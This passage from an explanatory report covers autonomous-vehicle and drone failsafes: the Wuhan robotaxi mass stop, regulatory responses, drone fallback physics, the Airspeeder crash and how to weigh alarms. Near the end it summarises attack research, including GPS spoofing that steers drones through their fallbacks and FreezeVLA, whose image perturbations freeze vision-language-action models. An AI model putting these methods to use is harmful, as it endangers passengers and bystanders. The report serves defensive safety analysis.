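Reports disagree about whether anyone drove into the stationary cars. The police said that passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt. *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), a report by the Spanish agency EFE published by Infobae, says there were no accidents. iFeng's commentary describes several rear-end collisions in which drivers could not avoid the cars in time. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026), in the Korean trade paper ETNews, also mentions a reported rear-end collision.

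Some light collisions without injuries would be consistent with the police statement and both Asian reports, and only EFE's wording would then be wrong. This is a guess, because nobody has published a count or a police record of a crash. Even if nobody was hurt, that would be weak evidence that the next blockage would be safe. If a lane carries 600 vehicles an hour and a car blocks it for two hours, 1,200 drivers each have to notice the car.

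Some passengers spent nearly two hours in their cars, according to local media cited by The Standard. The doors opened, but some people were too afraid to get out in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger's screen showed that staff would arrive in five minutes. After waiting ten, he pressed the SOS button and reached an operator, who offered a refund and told him he could leave the car. Another told reporters that the call was cut off each time he pressed the emergency button, and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to iFeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

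The emergency call system was evidently not ready for so many calls. If a company has ten recovery teams and each needs 20 minutes to reach a car and move it, a single stranded car waits 20 minutes, but when a hundred cars stop at once, the last waits more than three hours. A rule that stops the car and calls for help can therefore be reasonable for each car and still fail for the fleet, because there may not be enough free helpers. ETNews attributes a similar point to the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, that a safe stop can be right for one car but become a hazard for the city when dozens of cars stop together. Large numbers of Waymo's cars in San Francisco had stopped during a power cut the previous December.

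### Should a car stop when it loses its connection?

One argument for stopping a car that loses its connection is that the company can no longer see what it is doing, respond to its requests for help or tell it to make way for a fire engine. Chinese guidance from December 2023 lets fully driverless taxis operate with remote safety staff, with at least one person for every three cars, and a disconnected car has lost that supervision. An attack may also have caused the disconnection.

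But a lost connection does not damage the cameras, lidar, steering or brakes. If the driving software runs on board, the car can detect the road as well as before, so it can leave the ring road and park. Stopping at once in a fast lane gives up control that the car still has. The same is true when the car's server is under attack, unless the attacker has already changed the car's software.

A better rule would give the car a limited time to reach a suitable place, and have it stop in its lane only if it can't perceive the road or control its movement. The rule should not send every car to the same lay-by, and a driverless car without a connection needs an onboard map good enough to find a parking place. The decision is hardest when the alarm indicates only that "something is wrong", because the car can't distinguish a cut cable from an intruder in the driving software, and continuing for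 another kilometre is much riskier if there is an intruder.

### China's permit freeze and draft standard

In April, three Chinese agencies, including the industry ministry, met with officials from cities with robotaxi services or trials. They told local governments to review their own operations and strengthen monitoring. China had also stopped issuing new permits, according to *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg article published in The Straits Times. The freeze kept companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting trials or expanding to new cities. It didn't stop existing services, and Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said theirs were operating normally. Baidu's service in Wuhan stayed suspended.

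Bloomberg's report that China had suspended new autonomous vehicle permits relied on unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, as The Standard noted in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. Later evidence supports the report. According to the Straits Times, regulators finished an industry-wide review in late June and then gradually began issuing permits again in some cities. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen.

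Wuhan residents had been posting videos of Baidu's cars, some with safety drivers on board, since early July. By early August passengers could again hail cars in three districts, mostly outside the busy centre, iFeng reported. FintecDaily found that cars were easy to get in one of the districts but scarce in another. Restarting on quieter roads reduces the harm that another mass stop could do, but no cause has been published, so outsiders can't judge whether Baidu has made another stop less likely.

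China has been preparing a mandatory national standard for automated driving, and the drafters completed the version for final approval on 16 June 2026. According to iFeng's commentary, if a car's connection is unstable or its remote assistance has failed, that version requires the onboard system to carry out a reasonable control strategy rather than leave the problem to remote staff. A notice on the investor platform Webull says the standard covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 systems, in which a driver must still take over on request, and Level 4 systems.

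This addresses the weakness that the commentary identifies in Wuhan, but much depends on how "reasonable" is interpreted, because a car that brakes to a halt in the middle lane has also acted on its own. The requirement will help only if the accompanying tests cover where the car stops. It may predate the outage, because China's delegate had already described the national regulation at a UN meeting in January, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. She said that the regulation built on the UN's draft and added more detailed provisions.

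### The UN's global rules

The UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Countries voted on the rules twice because two treaties govern vehicle standards. Members of a 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without new checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The rules became UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 under the 1998 agreement, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

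The first global rules for self-driving cars were not yet in force in the summer. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official told the news agency AFP he expected them to take effect in January 2027. Manufacturers will have to show with evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety process, monitor their cars after sale and record safety-relevant data. The rules leave the manufacturer to argue that its response is safe enough, rather than prescribing one manoeuvre, and an authority or an assessor accepts or rejects the argument.

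GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* records a change in one annex table from "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026) has the same change for the parallel regulation. "Mitigated" is more accurate because it doesn't imply that the remaining risk is as small as possible.

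The drafts also had a reporting gap that matters for cases like Wuhan. Manufacturers had to report when a car failed to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed to reach. According to an SAE note from April 2026, GlobalAutoRegs' *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), the text required no report when a car reached that condition but stopped in an unsafe place, a term the regulation did not define, or came into conflict with other road users on the way.

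On that reading, a hundred cars could stop in the fast lanes of a ring road and each stop would count as a success under that item, although other reporting duties might still apply. The working group that wrote the rules has asked for permission to keep revising them, with at least two more rounds of amendments and the last drafts due by January 2029.

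## Why a drone cannot simply be switched off in the air

A multirotor, a drone that flies on four or more upward-facing propellers, stays up only while its motors turn, so it has no safe state until it is on the ground. A robotaxi that stops in a fast lane is also in danger, but it can stay there until someone moves it.

### Hovering and gliding

The motors of a multirotor hold it up, keep it level and steer it. The drone moves sideways by tilting, and it tilts by speeding up the propellers on one side. If the motors lose power, it loses lift, balance and steering together. If a helicopter's engine fails, the pilot can change the angle of the blades so that the air rushing up past them keeps them turning, and then use that rotation to soften the landing. Most drone propellers have a fixed angle and are too light to store enough energy for this.

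A fixed-wing drone gets its lift from air flowing over its wings, so it can glide without a motor. If it moves forward ten metres for each metre of height it loses, it can travel a kilometre from a height of 100 metres. Software or a pilot can steer it on the way down, as long as the flaps on its wings and tail still have power. Cutting the motor is therefore very different from cutting all power. According to *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the documentation for the open-source autopilot PX4, ending a fixed-wing flight by moving the outputs to preset positions might let the aircraft glide to safety. This is uncertain because neither software nor a pilot steers that glide.

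A fixed-wing drone can't stop in mid-air, so it has to circle while it waits. At 15 metres a second and a 15-degree bank, the circle is about 170 metres across, and wind carries the whole circle along. The drone can also travel a very long way with no one in control. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), mentions a 25 kg experimental drone that its operators lost over Latvia in May 2020 with enough fuel for 90 hours of flight. Latvia closed the airspace around Riga's airport, and searchers found the drone 13 days later in a tree. The report treats this as a loss of control, not an attack.

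### A fall from 30 metres

Suppose the delivery drone from the first section weighs 1.4 kg and its motors stop while it hovers at 30 metres. Without air drag, it falls for √(2*h*/*g*), or about 2.5 seconds, and hits the ground at 24 metres a second (87 km/h) with an energy of *mgh* = 1.4 × 9.81 × 30, or about 412 joules. PX4 restarts the motors if the operator reverses the kill switch within five seconds, but this drone reaches the ground in about half that time.

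If the drone is flying at 10 metres a second when the motors stop, it lands about 25 metres further on, and its forward speed adds another 70 joules of kinetic energy. The people in danger are therefore those ahead of the drone rather than directly underneath. Software that checks only the ground below could cut the power over an empty roof and drop the drone into the street beyond it.

The United States limits the harm that a small drone may do to people it flies over. Part 107 of the aviation rules, published online in the eCFR, the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, has four categories:

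| Category | Main condition for flying over people |
|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs no more than 0.55 pounds (250 g) |
| 2 | Injury less severe than a rigid object causes by transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 J) |
| 3 | The same with 25 foot-pounds (34 J), and no flight over open-air crowds |
| 4 | Has an airworthiness certificate and follows its operating limits |

Drones in the first three categories must also have no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. The Category 3 limit was unchanged in June 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 107.130 Category 3 operations*.

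An ordinary 1.4 kg drone that falls 30 metres lands with 28 times the energy in the Category 2 limit and 12 times that in the Category 3 limit. It would pass the first limit after falling 1.1 metres and the second after 2.5 metres. The comparison is rough because the limits refer to the injury, not the drone's own energy, and a drone that has a soft body or strikes a glancing blow passes on only part of its energy. Even so, the gap is large enough that the drone would probably hurt someone badly if it fell on them from that height.

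If drag grows with the square of speed, it reduces the energy on landing to ½*mv*ₜ²(1 − e^(−2*gh*/*v*ₜ²)), where *v*ₜ is the terminal speed, at which drag balances weight. With an assumed terminal speed of 20 metres a second, the drone lands after 2.8 seconds with about 216 joules, roughly half the drag-free figure but still 14 times the Category 2 limit. However high it started, it could not land with more than 280 joules.

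The AAIB report describes a 95 kg Airspeeder that fell from about 2,400 metres. Because of drag, it hit the ground with 24,800 joules, about 1% of the energy it would otherwise have had. That is still far more than the 140 joules that can be enough to kill. The investigators took the 140-joule figure from an oil and gas industry tool for assessing dropped objects, which assumes the victim is wearing a hard hat. It corresponds to a blunt 5 kg object falling about 3 metres.

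### The autopilot's fallbacks

A drone can't stay in the air with its motors off, so its autopilot needs other ways to respond to a problem. PX4's actions, from least to most severe, are to issue a warning, hold position, return, land and stop the motors. ArduPilot, the other widely used open-source autopilot, also offers return and landing as fallbacks. By default, PX4 first holds the drone in place for a set time so an operator can notice the problem and take over. If two problems occur together, it takes the more severe of the two actions.

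The fallbacks need different things, so an attack can remove some of them and leave others.

| Fallback | What the drone does | What it needs | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hovers, or circles if it has fixed wings | A position estimate and battery charge | GPS jamming or spoofing |
| Return | Flies back to its home position | Global position, a correct home position and enough charge for the trip | GPS jamming or spoofing, or a false home position |
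| Land | Comes down in place under control | A local position estimate and clear ground | False position or motion readings, or people below |
| Descend | Comes down level but drifts with the wind | Reliable tilt readings and plenty of clear ground | Sound that disturbs the gyroscope |
| Terminate | Stops the motors and may open a parachute | A working trigger, and clear ground or a parachute | Jamming of a remote trigger, or control of the autopilot |

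Most of the fallbacks in the table do not need a working command link, because they have to work when the link fails. An attacker who cuts the link still prevents the operator from correcting a bad choice. The autopilot also takes a short time to react. Until a timeout expires, a drone under manual control keeps following the last position of the pilot's sticks, so PX4's documentation warns that the timeout must be short.

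If a drone flying autonomously loses track of its position, PX4 tries to return, then to land and finally to descend. The final descent is gentle but inaccurate. At one metre a second, a drone takes 30 seconds to come down from 30 metres, and in a wind of 5 metres a second it can drift 150 metres on the way, six times as far as the falling drone travelled. The AAIB investigated a similar case, again without a reported attack, in which a DJI Matrice M600 had a GPS and compass error and switched to manual flight. By the time the pilot realised that it wasn't responding to the return command, it was out of sight, and it drifted until it hit the roof of a house.

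#### When the fallback does not start

PX4's position-loss fallback starts when position data stop arriving or the estimated error grows too large. A jammer can cause both, but a spoofer, which sends false GPS signals, may not trigger the fallback because the receiver keeps delivering data that look accurate. The drone may then hold its position or return using false coordinates, so an attacker could use these fallback maneuvers to move it.

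A drone with two GPS receivers has some protection against false signals. PX4 can compare the receivers' positions in flight and flag a disagreement of more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically that lasts for two seconds. By default it only issues a warning, though, and this check cannot detect a transmitter that deceives both receivers equally.

Losing the position can also disable a battery protection. PX4 estimates how long the flight home will take and starts it when the battery has just enough time left. Without a valid global position and home position, this function never starts, and it gives no warning. The same happens if nobody has entered the battery's capacity, which is blank by default. The drone then relies on fixed charge levels, which don't account for its distance from home. An attacker who keeps it hovering with false alarms could leave it with enough charge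 to land but not enough to return.

### Why the drone should not always land at once

Landing under power is much safer than falling. At one metre a second, the drone touches down with 0.7 joules of kinetic energy, almost 600 times less than in the drag-free fall. People can hear it coming and have time to move away. The remaining dangers are the spinning propellers and the place where it lands.

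A multirotor's usual fallback is to land where it is, which could be over a playground, a railway line or a road. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) warn in *SpecGuard* that a robotic vehicle that lands in response to an attack may come down in a hostile place or fall into the attacker's hands. Dash and colleagues make the same point about drones in earlier work on diagnosing attacks.

Theft is a serious risk because an attacker can choose where to trigger the alarm. Someone who wants the parcel could wait beside a quiet field on the delivery route and jam the drone as it passes. If the drone is programmed to land at once, the attacker gets the parcel and any data or passwords stored on board. Governments face the same risk. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones*, cite Iran's claim that it used a cyberattack to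 make an American surveillance drone land on its territory.

A better plan is for the operator to choose landing sites along the route before the flight. A drone that flies at 10 metres a second and can rely on its position estimate for one more minute can reach any site within 600 metres. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues also propose using an AI model to pick an empty roof over a crowded one from the drone's camera images, but they have not yet evaluated this. If the drone can't rely on its position estimate for even a minute, it may still be best to land at once, before the error grows.

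### Flying with missing propellers

All of these fallbacks except termination need working motors. If an attacker stops one motor or damage breaks a propeller, a quadcopter loses more than a quarter of its control.

A quadcopter has two propellers that turn clockwise and two that turn anticlockwise, with each pair on opposite corners. Their thrusts, in order round the drone, are *f*₁ to *f*₄. To hover, the four thrusts must add up to the drone's weight, *mg*. To stay level, opposite propellers must push equally, so *f*₁ = *f*₃ and *f*₂ = *f*₄. To keep the body from spinning, the two pairs must cancel each other's twisting force, so *f*₁ + *f*₃ = *f*₂ + *f*₄. The only way to meet all four conditions is for each propeller to carry a quarter of the weight.

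If propeller 1 stops, propeller 3 has to stop too, or the drone tips over. Propellers 2 and 4 can still carry the weight between them, but they turn the same way, and with no propellers turning the other way to balance them, the body starts to spin.

*Stability and control of a quadrocopter despite the complete loss of one, two, or three propellers* (Mueller and D'Andrea, 2014) describes a controller that keeps a drone flying after it loses propellers by letting it spin. The controller gives up control of the drone's heading and uses the remaining propellers to tilt the axis it spins around. Two propellers can tilt the drone about only one of its own axes, but that axis turns with the drone, so the controller can lean it in any direction by timing small changes in thrust to the rotation. In experiments, a quadcopter kept flying after losing one propeller and after losing two opposite ones.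 The paper tests the loss of three only in simulation.

When two propellers carry the drone's whole weight, each must produce twice its normal thrust, so the motors must be able to deliver that much. A propeller's power consumption grows roughly with the 1.5th power of thrust, so the drone uses about 40% more power in total and has less time to find a landing place. It also spins several times a second, which blurs its camera images.

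The 2014 experiments relied on an external camera system to track the drone. In *Autonomous Quadrotor Flight Despite Rotor Failure With Onboard Vision Sensors* (2021), Sun, Cioffi and colleagues used only onboard sensors to control a quadcopter's position after it lost one rotor. They compared an ordinary camera with an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures, and found that the event camera worked better in low light, when ordinary images blur most. This matters for a robot under attack because it may lose GPS and a motor at the same time.

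PX4 can detect a failed motor by comparing the current the motor draws with the current expected for its command. It can then leave that motor out of its calculations, or stop the opposite motor as well. The check needs electronics that report each motor's current, and thresholds calibrated for that drone.

These methods assume that the lost motor does nothing. An attacker may instead run it at full power, which can flip the drone in a fraction of a second. The right response is to cut power to that one motor, if the drone has a separate switch for it, and keep flying with the others. The controller also needs a working gyroscope and trustworthy software, so it can't help if the attacker controls the autopilot. Drones with eight propellers can usually lose one motor and still fly normally.

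### Flight termination and parachutes

Flight termination means deliberately ending a drone's flight at once, usually by stopping the motors. PX4 disables it by default because it is the worst fallback for most drones, though it is the best one in a few situations.

Stopping a drone's motors in flight does less harm than letting it continue when the ground below is clear and continued flight would endanger more people. A drone half a metre wide that falls straight down hits anyone standing within about half a metre of its landing point, an area of roughly 0.8 square metres. The chance of hitting someone is a little under 1% on a street with one person per 100 square metres, but close to certain in a crowd with two people per square metre. If an attacker is flying a drone towards a stadium, there is therefore a strong reason to end the flight over the car park outside, even at some risk to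 anyone walking there.

PX4's newest geofence, a virtual boundary for the flight, follows the same reasoning. Crossing an inner boundary triggers a mild response, such as holding position. The operator can also set the drone to terminate its flight if it crosses an outer boundary. The documentation advises separating the two by at least the drone's stopping distance, *v*²/(2*a*). At 12 metres a second and a deceleration of 3 m/s², this is 24 metres, plus a margin for wind and position error. Both boundaries depend on the position estimate, so a spoofer who shifts the estimate also shifts where the fence takes effect.

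A parachute can make the landing after termination much gentler. If it brings the 1.4 kg drone down at 5 metres a second, the drone lands with 17.5 joules of kinetic energy, between the two American limits. But a parachute needs height to open. If the autopilot takes one second to detect a tumble and the parachute takes another to open, the drone has already fallen about 20 of its 30 metres. A higher drone gives the parachute time to open, but then drifts with the wind. A descent from 100 metres takes 20 seconds, enough for a light wind of 5 metres a second to carry the drone 100 metres sideways.

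The parachute also has to open when the autopilot is compromised. PX4 can open it through the same software that flies the drone or in response to an external trigger, which the parachute standard ASTM F3322-18 requires. However, PX4's external trigger plugs into the autopilot, so malicious code there might ignore the signal. A safer design lets the trigger stop the motors and open the parachute without going through the autopilot. The trigger's remote command needs strong authentication, since anyone who could forge it could bring the drone down.

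The European Union's product regulation 2019/945, as amended in 2020, has a rule of this kind for class C5 drones, which are meant for flights near the pilot over a controlled area of ground. Unless it is on a tether, a C5 drone must give the pilot a way to end the flight that is independent of the automatic flight control system. The termination system must force the drone down, keep it from flying sideways under power and reduce the force of the impact, for example with a parachute. Separately, drones in the EU's low-risk "open" category that can deliver 80 joules on impact must not deliberately fly over uninvolved people, according to the AAIB.

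The American rules on flights over people, in the eCFR, require neither a parachute nor a termination system. Manufacturers of Category 2 and 3 drones have to show by test, analysis or inspection that an impact stays within the injury limit, and a parachute may be one way to do it. This leaves designers more freedom, but the rules don't require the protection to survive an attack on the autopilot, so the European rule is closer to what a compromised drone needs.

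### The Alauda Airspeeder: a kill switch that failed

On 4 July 2019, a pilot lost control of a 95 kg drone during a demonstration at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The drone, called the Airspeeder, was a three-quarter-size prototype of a racing aircraft that the Australian company Alauda planned to build for human pilots. About 200 guests were watching, and 35,000 people were at a public event nearby. Nobody reported an attack. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) could not establish why the pilot lost control, partly because the drone carried no flight recorder. Alauda investigated too and blamed a radio frequency conflict.

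The pilot lost control about 65 seconds after take-off. The drone's software was designed to keep the last throttle setting and level the aircraft if the radio link failed, which was a reasonable way to give the pilot time to reconnect. Here the last setting made the drone climb. The pilot told a colleague to use the kill switch, but it had no effect.

The drone climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 feet (2,400 metres), into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Then its battery ran down and it fell. It crashed in a field about 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its permitted area, according to the AAIB. No one was injured.

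The kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency, which was good practice. Almost everything else about it was poor:

- **It could fail unnoticed.** The radio link ran one way, so the crew could not tell whether the drone was still receiving. They had tested the switch before take-off, but they had not tested its range over the display area.
- **It failed in the wrong direction.** The relay that powered the flight controller stayed closed when the kill switch had no power. A broken switch therefore left the motors running.
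- **It was badly built.** The investigators found loose wiring and poor soldering, and every circuit assembly failed an industry workmanship standard. The control box had also been through a hard landing in another aircraft the day before.
- **It was slow to use.** A crew member had to type a command into a laptop.

Investigators found that the relay and a power lead had come off the switch's circuit board, possibly in the crash. After they reattached both parts, the switch worked every time.

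The safety plan depended on the drone's speed. The aviation regulator had approved flights up to 20 metres high at no more than 11 metres a second. If the crew cut the power at that height and speed, the drone would land 22 metres further on, and every second of delay would add 11 metres. The crew would have had to cut the power within 2.1 seconds to keep the drone inside the 45-metre safety zone, and within 4.8 seconds to keep it from reaching the spectators. European guidance assumes a reaction time of two seconds, so there was almost no margin. The drone also flew at up to 25 metres a second. At that speed, it would have travelled 50 metres even if the crew had cut the power instantly.

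The AAIB concluded that it would have been safer to cut the power automatically as soon as the radio link failed, because the drone would have crashed inside the display area, on ground the organisers had cleared. The investigators also preferred a relay that opens and cuts the power when the kill switch fails, like the fail-safe relays on factory machines. With that relay, a broken switch would have made the drone fall, but onto empty grass.

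This conclusion holds only because the grass is empty. The same rule on a delivery drone over a busy street would let anyone with a jammer drop it on pedestrians. A drone that loses its link there should fly to a prepared landing site. Cutting its motors automatically makes sense only if it is about to leave its permitted area for somewhere more dangerous, or is already falling and has a parachute to open.

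## Deciding how far to trust an alarm and how strongly to respond

Stopping a car or drone unnecessarily can injure people, so the response should depend on how likely the alarm is to be real. That likelihood is usually very low, even with a good detector, because attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs 2,500 robotaxis, each driving 20 hours a day, and each car's detector raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours. The fleet drives 50,000 hours a day, so it has 50 false alarms a day, or 18,250 a year. If an attacker breaks into one car a year and the detector catches the attack, only one alarm in 18,251 is real. An engineer testing a single car would see a false alarm only every 50 days and might reasonably call that a good detector.

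In general, the share of alarms that are real is *dr*/(*dr* + *f*), where *r* is the number of attacks per hour, *d* is the fraction of attacks the detector catches and *f* is the number of false alarms per hour. Catching every attack instead of half would at most double this share. Reducing false alarms can raise it by more than that, and cutting them to a tenth would raise it to about one in 1,800.

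False alarms also build up because a detector makes so many checks. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) describes this problem in teams of robots, where the chance of wrongly flagging a normal robot grows with every action it performs. If a detector flags 0.1% of normal actions, a robot that performs 1,000 independent actions has a 63% chance of at least one flag. One remedy in the paper is to average over everything the robot has done so far, but a robot with a long normal record could then misbehave for a while before the average changed much.

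Raising the detector's threshold also reduces false alarms, but it gives an attacker more room to falsify readings without setting off the alarm. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) examines this trade-off by simulating 1,000 randomly generated systems for 100 seconds each, without an attack. With the paper's state estimator, engineers could often set the threshold 25% below the level that rules out false alarms without significantly increasing false alarms. But the simulations total only about 28 hours per threshold, too little to reliably reveal false alarms that occur once in 1,000 hours.

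Alarms that arrive together are much stronger evidence. The invented fleet has about 2.5 false alarms an hour, so 20 in the same minute would almost certainly have a common cause. That cause might still be a faulty update or a network failure rather than an attack, as in the malfunction that stopped Baidu's cars in Wuhan.

### From closer monitoring to a power cut

A robot can respond to an alarm in several ways between ignoring it and stopping, and the less disruptive responses make sense on weaker evidence.

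| Response | What the robot does | Cost if the alarm is false | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Compares its sensors more often and records more data | Computing power and staff time | At least one sensor the attacker has not reached |
| Reduced speed | Lowers its energy and stopping distance | A delay | Working brakes and a true speed reading |
| Controlled stop | Stops under power on its current path | A longer delay, and perhaps a blocked road | Brakes and a clear path ahead |
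| Move to a safer place | Parks off the road or flies to a prepared landing site | An abandoned trip | Steering, position and a view of the surroundings |
| Power cut | Removes power from its actuators | Anything from a restart to a fatal crash | A switch the attacker cannot reach |

A robot doesn't need to go through these responses in order. A cleaning robot can go straight from closer monitoring to cutting power, while a drone should cut power only after nearly everything else has failed.

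Software can choose the response automatically. *REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024) lists 33 responses for a car, including taking no action, adding records, isolating a component and entering a safe mode. Its software scores the attack's effect on safety, money, operation and privacy as 0, 1, 10 or 100. It also scores the surroundings, such as the car's speed, the state of the road and nearby objects, so the same intrusion can call for a stronger response on a motorway than in a car park. The software then compares the benefits and drawbacks of the possible responses.

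On a small onboard computer, the slowest of Hamad and colleagues' methods for choosing a response took 30 milliseconds on average, during which a car at 30 metres a second travels 90 centimetres. The usual alternative is to send the data to the manufacturer's security centre and wait for an expert. The researchers cite a warning from the EU's cyber security agency that responding to a highly critical attack could take days or weeks. However, they tested their system on only two attack scenarios, so their results show that it is fast but not that it usually chooses well.

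Engineers also need a way to measure whether a mild response helps. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) simulates detectors that catch between 50% and 95% of attacks on robots that find their position from camera images. It measures position errors and how much of the route the robot drives at an unsafe speed. The speed measure is more useful than the detector's accuracy alone because it includes what the robot does after the alarm.

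### When a stop is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the robot is really under attack, *S* the loss from a stop and *A* the loss from an unanswered attack. Assume that a stop causes the same loss whether or not the alarm is real, and that it prevents all the loss from an attack. Carrying on causes an average loss of *pA*, so the robot should stop when *pA* > *S*, which means when *p* exceeds *S*/*A*.

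If a home robot chops vegetables with an arm that is safe without power, stopping it needlessly might cost £2 for the minute someone spends restarting it. An attacker who takes over the arm might cause an injury that costs £100,000. With these invented figures, the robot should stop if the chance that an alarm is real is above one in 50,000. It should therefore stop even for an alarm with a one in 18,251 chance of being real.

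The threshold is much higher for a car on a motorway. Suppose that one in 1,000 controlled stops in a traffic lane leads to a serious crash costing £1 million. An unneeded stop then costs £1,000 on average. If an unanswered attack would also cause a £1 million crash, the threshold is one in 1,000, and the same alarm is 18 times too weak to justify stopping. Stopping for every alarm would cause about 18 serious crashes a year and prevent one.

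The car can still slow down. A response that costs *C* and prevents a fraction *e* of the harm is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *C*/(*eA*). Slowing from 30 to 22 metres a second, about the speed of a lorry, cuts the car's kinetic energy by 46%. If the delay costs £5 and the lower speed prevents a tenth of the harm, the threshold is one in 20,000, so slowing down is just worth it. The car should choose a stronger response only when the extra harm it prevents outweighs its extra cost.

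The attack rate is the least certain number. If attackers strike once every ten years instead of once a year, slowing down is no longer worthwhile. At that rate, stopping the kitchen robot isn't worthwhile either if its alarms are just as unreliable.

The rule also gives the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. For the motorway car, this is the attack rate multiplied by *A*/*S*, or one false alarm per 18,250 hours. The detector in the example exceeds that limit, raising one per 1,000 hours.

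Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, derived a similar limit for robot arms controlled by AI models. Their robots failed by themselves, without an attacker. The researchers saved the state of a simulated robot at many points during a task, then restored each state and tried different responses, 128,340 times in all. In simplified form, their limit is

*f*\* = *q*/(1 − *q*) × (cost saved by stopping a failing attempt) / (cost of interrupting a good one),

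where *q* is the share of attempts that fail and *f*\* is the share of successful attempts that the monitor can afford to interrupt. Even an ideal detector that spotted every failure immediately could interrupt only 2.0–3.3% of the successful attempts before it did more harm than good. The limit is low partly because a failing attempt in these tests only wasted time. An attack that could injure someone would make a stop far more valuable, but attacks are also far rarer than failed attempts at picking up a block.

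Acting on the most likely explanation for an alarm is a poor rule, because an unlikely attack may be the costliest one to miss. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, simulated an oilfield where a sensor might be worn, affected by heat or dust, or under attack. Their software detected attacks quickly but identified only 42% of them correctly when the alarm went off. In a mix where 2% of cases were attacks, they compared several rules using invented costs:

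| Rule after an alarm | Average cost per case |
|---|---|
| Call the security team every time | 1.59 |
| Act on the most likely cause | 1.34 |
| Choose the action with the lowest expected cost | 0.95 |
| The same, with the option of asking an analyst | 0.81 |
| The same, but deciding six hours later | 0.74 |

Waiting six hours helped because the software then identified 73% of the attacks correctly. But the model includes no penalty for waiting. Aljumaily and colleagues calculate that deciding immediately is better if each hour of an attack does more than about 0.4–0.8% of the harm of missing it completely. An attack on a moving robot will nearly always exceed that.

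### What the rule leaves out

A car at motorway speed travels 300 metres while it spends ten seconds checking an alarm. The check may greatly reduce uncertainty about the attack, but the harm may be done by then. The rule should therefore use the harm that a stop could still prevent at each moment, an amount that falls as the attack continues.

The people harmed by a stop may not be the ones who set *S*. A company that counts only lost fares and towing, and not the risk to a passenger stuck in a fast lane, will set the threshold too low and stop its cars too often. A stop also does more harm when many robots stop together, as they did in Wuhan.

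Some responses make things worse. The Cruise car did this when it malfunctioned and pulled over with a pedestrian underneath, which would have been the wrong response however likely a collision was. The harm was milder in the *RESCUE* tests, where a fixed recovery movement reduced the robot's chances of success in some settings. In another setting, the movement helped. Across 66 failed attempts, the robot still had a reasonable chance of success at some point in 14 if it simply carried on, and in 34 if it also had the option of the recovery movement.

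An attacker can also manipulate the probability itself. When the oilfield study added an attacker who knew how the detector worked, the software detected a problem in 45% of cases but almost never identified it as an attack. An attacker who wants the robot to stop might instead make the alarm as convincing as possible.

### When the attacker wants the robot to stop

An attacker may want to interrupt an operation, steal a parcel or block a road. In those cases the alarm is true and *p* is close to one, but stopping the robot causes the harm instead of preventing it.

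Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, demonstrated this on a Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery. To protect the patient and the people nearby, its software halts both arms if a command would move them too fast or outside the permitted area. From a computer on the same network, the researchers could trigger this emergency stop repeatedly, so that nobody could properly reset the robot. They concluded that a feature that makes the robot safer in normal use may make it less safe under attack. The operators in the experiments were students moving rubber blocks, but a surgeon who had just made a cut would need the arms to keep working, or at least to withdraw.

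Noh, Kwon and colleagues (*Tractor Beam*, 2019) went further by using drones' fallbacks to move them. They wanted to remove hostile drones from places such as airports, where jamming would leave a drone hovering or make it land. They used false GPS signals to steer four consumer models (two from DJI and one each from Parrot and 3DR) in any direction they chose. The drones flew within 3 to 20 degrees of the intended direction, depending on the model. The evidence comes from field experiments and simulations.

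The weakness was in how the drones recovered after losing GPS. The DJI and Parrot models started using GPS again once they had a signal, even a false one. Noh and colleagues write that the recovery procedure "was designed without considering GPS spoofing". The 3DR model did not return to GPS automatically, and the researchers could steer it with false signals only until its fallback started. Staying off GPS is therefore safer, but the drone then hovers without it until a pilot takes over or the battery runs low.

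An attacker can also stop a robot without setting off any alarm. Wang, Li and colleagues (*FreezeVLA*, 2025) attacked vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. Their small changes to the camera image made the model output no movement, whatever the instruction. The attack worked 76.2% of the time on average across three models, ranging from 59.8% to 95.4%. Random changes of the same size had no effect on two of the models and rarely affected the third.

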